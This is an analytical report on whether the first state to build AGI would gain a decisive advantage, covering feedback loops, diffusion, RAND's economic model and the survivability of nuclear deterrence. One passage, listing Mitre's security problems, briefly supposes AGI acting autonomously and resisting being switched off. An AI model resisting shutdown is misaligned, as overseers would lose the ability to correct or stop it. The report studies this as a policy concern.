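# Artificial general intelligence as a strategic prize: how great powers reason about being first, and what it does to stability

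## The idea that the first state to build AGI wins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically or militarily relevant cognitive work at least as well as people can. Many national-security analysts hold that the first state to build it could gain a lasting advantage over every rival, and they usually have the United States and China in mind. Strategists call the benefit of being first a first-mover advantage. It may be lasting or temporary, as when a country fields a new kind of aircraft a few years before its neighbours. Even a mistaken belief in a lasting advantage has consequences, because governments act on what they expect a technology to do, and they have to form that expectation before anyone can test it.

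### A race with no visible finish line

Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes widely. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on the subject and let each author choose a definition. In the resulting collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the editors note that most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable or relevant tasks at or above human level, over a general range and with a degree of autonomy. All of these terms can be interpreted strictly or loosely, so a system that writes software better than nearly any engineer but cannot run a supply depot is AGI under some interpretations and not others.

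Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The threshold for it is also unclear, and some analysts no longer try to separate it from AGI. For example, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) groups both under the label "advanced AI".

The dispute over what counts as AGI matters for strategy. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, within days from its fallout, but AGI offers no such signal. A government may be unsure whether its own laboratories have crossed the line, and it will know less about a rival's. It could conclude that it has lost when it is ahead, or keep racing after AGI has arrived. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her paper for the 2025 collection,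 sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI when each side has to guess at the other's progress.

There may also be more than one race. In an article cited by the collection's editors, Mitre and Colin Kahl count five separate AI races between the United States and China, and Jackson's pentathlon analogy makes a similar point. If so, coming first in one of them settles less than the word "race" implies.

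### What nuclear strategists mean by stability

Analysts of the AGI race borrow most of their vocabulary from nuclear strategy, where the terms have fairly exact meanings.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines provide it because they can survive at sea even if an attacker destroys every base on land. A state with this ability can use deterrence by punishment, threatening an enemy with unbearable harm if it attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union did this by holding each other's cities at risk. Deterrence by denial means convincing an enemy that its attack would fail, for example by putting missiles in concrete silos so that an attacker cannot count on destroying them. Both ideas also apply to AGI. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that a state can harden or hide its AGI facilities,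 or threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks them.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms in haste. Crisis stability is low when whoever shoots first does much better. Nuclear bombers parked in the open on a few airfields create this danger, because their owner must use them early or risk losing them. Arms-race stability concerns the years of peace between crises. The United States and the Soviet Union sought it in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that neither would need ever more missiles to get through the other's. A policy can improve one kind of stability while weakening the other. Two states that compete to build missile submarines are in an arms race, yet each new submarine makes a surprise attack less attractive.

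The security dilemma underlies many arms races. When one state acts to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond in kind. A missile shield is the standard nuclear example. Its owner may want it only for protection, but a shield works best against the few missiles a rival would have left after a first strike, so the rival has reason to see it as preparation for one.

The last two terms, preventive and pre-emptive attack, differ in timing. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when no Iraqi bomb was imminent. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked, for example by launching its missiles because it thinks the enemy is hours from launching. An attack on a half-built AGI project would be preventive, but the distinction blurs if leaders think a rival would use a finished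 AGI against them within days.

### From the last invention to the decisive lead

The idea that the first AGI would be decisive predates the present rivalry and was not originally about states. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

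Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the quotations gathered in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He describes a possible "fizzle", in which each round of added intelligence buys a smaller improvement than the last. Good also set a condition that Yudkowsky's quotation leaves out, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In Good's version, any prize would go to humanity as a whole.

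In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered competition between projects to build superintelligence. He asked whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, gives his definition of the term: technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Whether a project gains such an advantage depends on how far ahead of the next one it is. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. Even a lead that short could matter if progress speeds up as a project nears superintelligence, because a runner-up that started just behind could still be far inferior when the leader gets there. Bostrom was writing about projects, which might be companies or small teams, but he thought states might notice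 what was coming and take a project over.

Grace's summary includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that still seems to me the right place to begin.

Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. But a state that already produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold increase to match all the others combined, and it has less reason than a company to sell its technology to rivals. The objection is therefore much weaker when the contestants are states, though the point about technologies spreading still holds.

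Bostrom's standard is also demanding. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a dominant state might need to be safe from any attack, present or future. For example, the four-year American nuclear monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the scientists of the period, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. The same essay recalls that the physicist Leo Szilárd had pressed for the bomb because he believed he was racing Hitler, though Germany turned out to have no bomb within reach.

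### "The United States must win"

Leopold Aschenbrenner framed the contest as one between nations. In the chapter *the free world must prevail* of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore lead. According to a course page from Aalborg University, he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he later founded an AI investment fund, the same page says.

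He argues that the advantage would come from faster research. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give an equally lopsided advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough. He thinks the leading state would be able to disarm even a nuclear power.

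Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy supports less than he concludes from it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had large quantities of superior equipment and forces that had trained with it for years. A lead in superintelligence would at first be a lead only in designs. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow progress, but replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a lot. He relies on rapidly multiplying robot factories to produce the equipment. Such factories may come, but his argument then depends on a second large assumption in addition to superintelligence itself.

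### How the idea entered security policy

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a RAND paper on five hard national security problems that AGI presents. On 25 March Mitre took them to a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones. In his written testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described the problems as follows:

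1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind, which he calls a "splendid first cyber strike" after the nuclear planners' term for an attack that leaves no means of retaliation.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the things that military power depends on, such as the balance between hiding forces and finding them, or between precision and mass.
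3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including malicious software.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs, possibly one that resists attempts to switch it off.
5. **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might itself bring on conflict, as countries and companies race for dominance and misread one another.

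The claim about being first rests on wonder weapons and instability. The wonder weapon argument depends on whether AGI can actually produce such a weapon, whereas states' beliefs about AGI are enough to cause instability. Mitre told the senators that perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of whether it favours the first mover, could matter as much as the technology itself. In discussing systemic shifts, however, he draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation to note that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. A state could therefore build AGI first and still lose to a rival whose armed forces put it to better use.

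Mitre is much more tentative than Aschenbrenner, qualifying nearly every claim in his testimony with "might" or "could" where *Situational Awareness* mostly uses "will". He still takes the prize seriously, and in the video that RAND published with the testimony he urges the government to look for pathways to a wonder weapon and to prepare for the possibility that China gets ahead. These two aims conflict, since an American search for a wonder weapon would alarm Beijing. In a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed more generally that progress on one problem could make another worse.

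The idea has since spread well beyond RAND. By December 2025, policy proposals ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military pre-emption against anyone close to building AGI, according to a commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The idea has also reached professional military writing. In a scenario from *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, China announces its own AGI in 2027 after stealing from Silicon Valley, while the US government takes emergency powers to seize OpenAI. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate as polarised and looks for a security architecture that would maintain enough stability among the competitors.

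### The chain of claims

Taken apart, the belief that the first state wins consists of five claims.

1. AGI comes first to one state, and its rivals do not get it soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner himself saw a weakness here: in 2024 he judged security at American laboratories so poor that China could simply steal what it needed.
2. The lead grows. Good's feedback loop is the main reason to expect this, and the tendency of technologies to spread is the main reason to doubt it.
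3. The lead becomes military power, which takes factories and trained forces as well as ideas.
4. Rivals cannot answer, even with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks they could not. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks mutual nuclear vulnerability will outlast AGI.
5. Everyone foresees all this, and acts on it before it happens.

The prize is decisive only if the first four claims are all true. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent. The claim about foresight can be true even if one of the others is false, because leaders can wrongly expect a decisive prize and race or attack because of that expectation. They might do so even if they thought such a prize unlikely, since most governments would not accept a one-in-four chance of permanent subjection to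 a rival without acting.

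## How an early lead could grow or fade

The first AGI would be a decisive prize only if the state that built it kept pulling further ahead. Technological leaders have seldom done this, because competitors copy what works, hire the people who made it and avoid the leader's mistakes. This is roughly how Britain lost its early lead in machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors. People who expect AGI to break the pattern think its owner could use it to build better versions faster than rivals could copy them.

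Whether an early lead grows or fades therefore depends on two rates, and a toy example, invented for this report along with its numbers, shows how much the difference between them matters. Suppose the leader's systems are better than the follower's by a proportion g. Feedback widens this gap at a yearly rate f, while diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, narrows it at a yearly rate d. The gap then changes at the rate (f − d)g. If the leader starts 10 per cent ahead (g = 0.10) and f − d is 0.4 a year, the gap grows to about 0.33 after three years. If f − d is −0.4 a year, it shrinks to about 0.03 over the same period.

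Doubling the initial lead would double both results, but it would not turn a fading lead into a growing one. A small lead can therefore grow into dominance while a large one fades. It is also easy to misjudge whether a lead will grow or fade. If f is 1.0, the gap grows when d is 0.6 and fades when d is 1.4, and nobody can yet measure either rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

### AI that speeds up AI research

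The best-known source of feedback is the loop Good described. In today's terms, researchers look for algorithms that get more ability out of the same computing power. A capable AI system does part of that work, the improved algorithms produce a more capable system, and that system does a larger part of the next round.

How strong would this loop have to be to keep accelerating by itself, with no extra staff or computing power? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition by multiplying three quantities:

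- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above one, each round of improvement makes the next round proportionally faster. If it is below one, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

The measure of capability is an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is near 1. The third is about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

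The evidence so far falls short of a 15 per cent productivity gain per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4 or 5 per cent a point.

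These figures are averages over a period when the return was probably rising, so the current return could be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In September Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

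The work people still do, however, limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only a third faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. Experiments are another likely bottleneck, since a thousand automated researchers would still have to share the chips they need to test their ideas.

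Cunningham and colleagues also expect some bursts of rapid progress to end. Software that already uses a chip at half its potential can at most double in efficiency, however capable the system improving it. AI may also improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly at the messier tasks that make up most of an economy.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, METR doubts surveys like the one behind the fourfold figure, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. But METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, so doubts about the surveys are a weak reason to be confident that the loop is harmless.

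Faster progress does not necessarily widen the gap between two countries, because the follower may also be using AI to speed up its research. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a whole and say little about leaders and followers, but they note that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in effective capability. This could happen, for example, if the follower stays the same length of time behind while progress speeds up. Suppose AI capability rises 15 points a year and the follower is six months behind, so it trails by 7.5 points. If progress becomes three times as fast and the follower is still six months behind, it trails by 22.5 points.

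### Data from use and money from sales

A lead could also grow through deployment. Customers reveal where a system fails and which answers they find useful, and the developer trains the next version on that data. The better version then attracts more customers. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, calls this a "development flywheel". He concedes that there is no empirical precedent for how much use would improve quality or how much better quality would increase use.

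Researchers disagree about how much data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and another that better algorithms let a model learn more from the data it has, so data will not become a bottleneck. Filtering the text used in early training seems to help only once, whereas developers can keep producing new exercises for later training. Wide deployment also helps the leader's rivals, because anyone who can use a system can study and imitate its answers.

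The third feedback loop is financial. A firm spends its revenue on chips and data centres, which let it train larger models and serve more customers, and this brings in more revenue. At present the loop depends heavily on investors' expectations. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. Investors who believe that AGI will be decisive may therefore fund the hardware that helps to make it decisive, and a government with the same belief could fund that hardware through taxes.

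Hardware takes longer to copy than an idea. According to the estimates Sytsma uses, a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years to build, and a chip factory between two and a half and six and a half years. These build times delay the leader's expansion, but they also delay a follower that has already learned how to build the software. Local opposition can also limit construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

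### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report combines the three loops in one model. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a condition in which an early lead reinforces itself, widening gaps in productivity and income. Eventually, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" to economics. It describes a capacity for dominance, and Sytsma leaves open whether a state could turn that capacity into political or military control.

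The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of AI, in its deployment across the economy and in computing hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe the core of it:

- yearly change in the quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

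The number λx corresponds to f − d in the toy example. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower, and the lead then grows whatever the other numbers are. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. The number λz is always negative in his simulations, so a deployment gap will close on its own. β stands for what the leader learns from deployment, and ρ for the extra deployment that better AI brings.

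A lead can also grow when λx is negative, provided that β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Quality and deployment then reinforce each other faster than the two gaps would close on their own. For example, if each gap would close at 20 per cent a year on its own, λx × λz is 0.04, and the lead grows if β and ρ are both just above 0.2. When hardware is scarce, the condition depends instead on how readily the leader turns extra income into chips and data centres. A shortage that holds everyone back can then leave only the richer side able to afford more hardware.

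The model can therefore produce either convergence, in which copying and catch-up wear down the initial lead, or divergence, in which the lead compounds. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and uncertain parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the scenario, the two sides converged in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 per cent.

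Longer head starts made the extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged, just as a larger initial g in the toy example would not change whether the gap grows or shrinks. In the remaining runs, the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. These cases also count as "decisive" under the definition, though few governments would describe them that way.

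Self-improving AI was involved in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Only 2 reached it through the development flywheel, because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware. In a plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took as little as three years.

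These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of draws, and all of those draws put the model in the divergent regime. With a range of −0.30 to 0.10, λx would have been positive in a quarter of draws.

The upper limit of the range also rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts with an estimate that automation could speed up progress in AI software about fourfold. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have imitated what they can. Nobody has measured that last fraction, and it is very close to what the model is supposed to estimate.

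The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it, and it leaves out third countries and alliances. In the model, the follower does not catch up faster as the gap widens, though in reality there is more to copy from a leader who is far ahead. Sytsma notes that including this effect would make the gap very large but finite, instead of letting it grow without limit. A hundredfold gap after 20 years would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout, which no country has done against a major rival.

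The report usefully separates the mechanisms, because they respond differently to what a follower does. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader was five times richer, and tried two strategies. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of hardware, for instance through controls on advanced chips. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and procurement rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each strategy prevented the hundredfold gap.

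| Strategy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Sytsma concludes that a follower gains most by acting early, and that timing may matter more than force. His results best support the advice about timing when the AI improves itself. In those runs, strong denial succeeded only about a quarter of the time even if the follower began early, and its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early starting points, and the table shows that its strength mattered a great deal, though that column rests on only about 80 runs.

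A follower who takes the advice has to act on a forecast. At first the gap in income may look like any other temporary lead, and by the time it is fivefold and the danger is obvious, the best moment to act has passed.

### How followers catch up

Diffusion works through several channels, and each gives the follower something different. The oldest is published research. A paper that explains why a method works saves its readers from repeating the failed experiments behind it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says China has been catching up with the United States in published research, and it warns against assuming that America's advantage in talent will last.

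Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and adapt the model without paying for the training. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. The imitator can gain a skill without having the weights or methods behind it, but it needs access to the stronger model.

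Theft can be faster than any of these, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A thief would immediately have the leader's current system, ending the leader's advantage in software. The thief would still need the chips to run that system at scale, and the staff and methods to improve it. If research is self-reinforcing, the thief could use the stolen copy to start its own cycle of improvement, but the leader would still have more hardware and could run more automated researchers on the same weights.

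Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) roughly measures the gap using ratings from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, while the best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were rated 1,449 and 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, so these differences imply that Anthropic's model would win about 58 per cent of votes against Alibaba's and 61 per cent against DeepSeek's. A user might not notice a lead of this size in a single conversation.

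However, the gap between closed and open-weight models widened again after diffusion had nearly eliminated it. On a chess-style rating scale, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and by 3.3 per cent in March 2026. These percentages mean little in themselves because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but at a rating of about 1,500 they correspond to the closed model winning roughly 51 and 57 per cent of votes.

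Arena is also a weak test of the claims about AGI. Its voters mostly judge answers to ordinary questions, which may not distinguish a slightly better model from one that is much better at research. It covers only released models, so it cannot show a lead that a laboratory keeps private. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems would slow distillation and disappear from the rankings when its rivals most wanted to know how far ahead it was. Laboratories in both countries have also released newer models since March.

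The best-known case of catching up is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, through greater efficiency and despite American controls on chip exports. Sytsma's summary takes this as a sign that rivals can contest a lead in capability, but argues that greater efficiency does not necessarily close a gap in deployment and certainly does not close one in infrastructure. A rival's efficiency gains can also help the leader, because once DeepSeek had published its methods, an American laboratory could apply them with far more computing power.

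### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that, in the long run, spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing widely through the economy matters more than having the best system. Germany led the United States in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but America pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and mass-production methods across many industries. Japan led in parts of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States gained more from computers because it used them more widely.

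Ding argues that diffusion depends more on having many competent engineers, and institutions that train them, than on a few brilliant inventors. If he is right about AI, a country could build AGI first and still gain less from it than a rival that built it second but had more firms able to use it. Horowitz's history of military innovation suggests that the same is true of armed forces. Michael Mazarr, whose work is introduced in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), similarly treats success in the AI era as a social challenge and not only a technological one.

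Unlike an electric motor, AGI could do the engineering work needed to put it to use. It could study a factory's business, write the software that connects its systems and train the staff. If so, the shortage of skilled people that slowed earlier technologies would matter much less, and a lead in invention would quickly become a lead in use. Sytsma's model allows for this with ρ, the effect of better AI on deployment.

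The reply is strongest for work done on a computer. An AGI could not by itself grant a building permit, persuade a hospital to accept legal responsibility for its decisions, or produce the electricity it needs. Followers would also benefit, because a rival whose system was a little worse but good enough to manage its own adoption could spread it just as fast. The contest would then again depend on who had more hardware and fewer obstacles.

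Adoption has been slow so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI systems in that period were far from AGI, so the survey is better evidence about organisations than about what a system able to reorganise them would do.

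It is also unclear which country would gain if adoption decided the outcome. The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), the research arm of a consulting firm, describes China as a "fast follower" in frontier models that concentrates on rapid adoption across its economy. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries give conflicting results, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. In January 2026, the US Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the president, expected AI to widen the gaps between national economies and the United States to benefit most, according to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*. That forecast assumes that current investment and policy trends continue.

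Fast adoption also has drawbacks. Jackson proposes measuring a country's gains from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that was first to build the best systems could fall behind one that was better at absorbing failures. This cannot happen in Sytsma's model, where AGI is assumed to work reliably wherever it is deployed.

### Knowing which way the gap is moving

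All this would be more useful strategically if governments could tell which regime they were in. Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback, such as how fast deployment grows and how much income goes into new hardware, instead of waiting for a particular capability to appear. The research loop is the hardest part to observe. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for an infection. When it is above one, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of research. The number can pass one before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it is below one, for example because companies are buying more chips.

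Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20 per cent of the published results in one test of research skill in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But the company says such benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and CSET warns that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

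A rival government sees even less of this than the companies' own governments do, so it has to infer from events whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The release of DeepSeek-R1 could mean that AI is spreading as earlier technologies did, or that DeepSeek blocked one route to dominance for a while and left the others open. Officials in Washington and Beijing can each cite the release in support of what they already believe.

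## Whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Suppose one state pulls far ahead, and after ten years it has a hundred times its rival's income and much better conventional weapons. How much could the leading state take from its rival if the rival can still destroy a dozen of the leading state's cities?

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state with AGI still could not safely take the things a nuclear-armed rival cares about most. He uses "AGI" for anything from current systems to superintelligence, so that his argument covers even the most powerful systems proposed. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he holds that nuclear weapons changed politics mainly because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state needed large forces to be safe from invasion, and those took people and money. North Korea has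 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its missiles make it very dangerous to invade.

Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. To avoid this contest over risk, the winner of the AGI race would have to take away the loser's second-strike capability.

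### Three ways to disarm a rival

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, and again on the podcast 80,000 Hours, whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker could try a splendid first strike, destroying all of a rival's weapons before the rival can launch them. It could disable the command network that carries the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches.

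The hard part of a splendid first strike is finding the weapons that move. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, and AI is well suited to hunting for them because the task involves recognising patterns in more data than human analysts can read. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. He is more doubtful about submarines. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the strike would fail if even one submarine survived.

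Winter-Levy calls cyberattacks on nuclear command networks the largest uncertainty. Vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, but nuclear powers protect these networks better than nearly anything else they own and run several in parallel. Some have also arranged to retaliate even if the network fails. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation if the Soviet leadership was wiped out.

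Missile defence has to work in under half an hour, against warheads travelling among decoys that cost far less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

China is the usual example for asking how good an attack would have to be, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American or Russian one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that China has about 620 warheads. Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026) reports the same figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but the two figures are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda also wrote the institute's chapter, *World nuclear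 forces* (2026). The estimate is also less firm than it looks, because Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos.

If a country had 600 warheads and an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, six would survive on average. The chance that none survived would be 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.24 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one.

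A larger arsenal makes this harder still. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Against 1,000 warheads, the same attack would leave an average of ten, and the chance of leaving none would fall to about 0.004 per cent.

But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each warhead survives or fails independently. Warheads on the same submarine would be lost together, and a failure of the command network could prevent every missile from launching. In each row of the table, any given warhead has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed or made unusable, and an average of six remain usable.

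| How the warheads' fates are linked | Chance that none can retaliate |
|---|---|
| All 600 are independent | 0.24% |
| 60 groups of ten, each group sharing one fate | 55% |
| The command network fails with probability 0.9; if it holds, the attack destroys each warhead with probability 0.9 | 90% |
| All 600 share one fate | 99% |

The command network is therefore the most worrying of the three targets. An attacker that could disable it nine times in ten would need only a moderately effective attack on the weapons to reach the same average. But if the network survived, about 60 warheads would be left to retaliate, and the attacker could not know beforehand whether the network would fail.

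Missile defence would also change the result. If the 600 warheads are again independent and a shield stops nine in ten of those that survive, the chance that none gets through rises from 0.24 per cent to about 55 per cent. Two imperfect systems can do much better together than either alone, provided that the same countermeasure does not defeat both.

China's deterrent is weaker than its warhead count implies because of how it currently stores its warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think it keeps nearly all of them separate from their launchers, so few could be used immediately to retaliate against a surprise attack, and a strike on one storage site could destroy all the warheads there. In a crisis, China could move warheads to the missiles, and the Pentagon expects it to keep many more at higher readiness by 2030.

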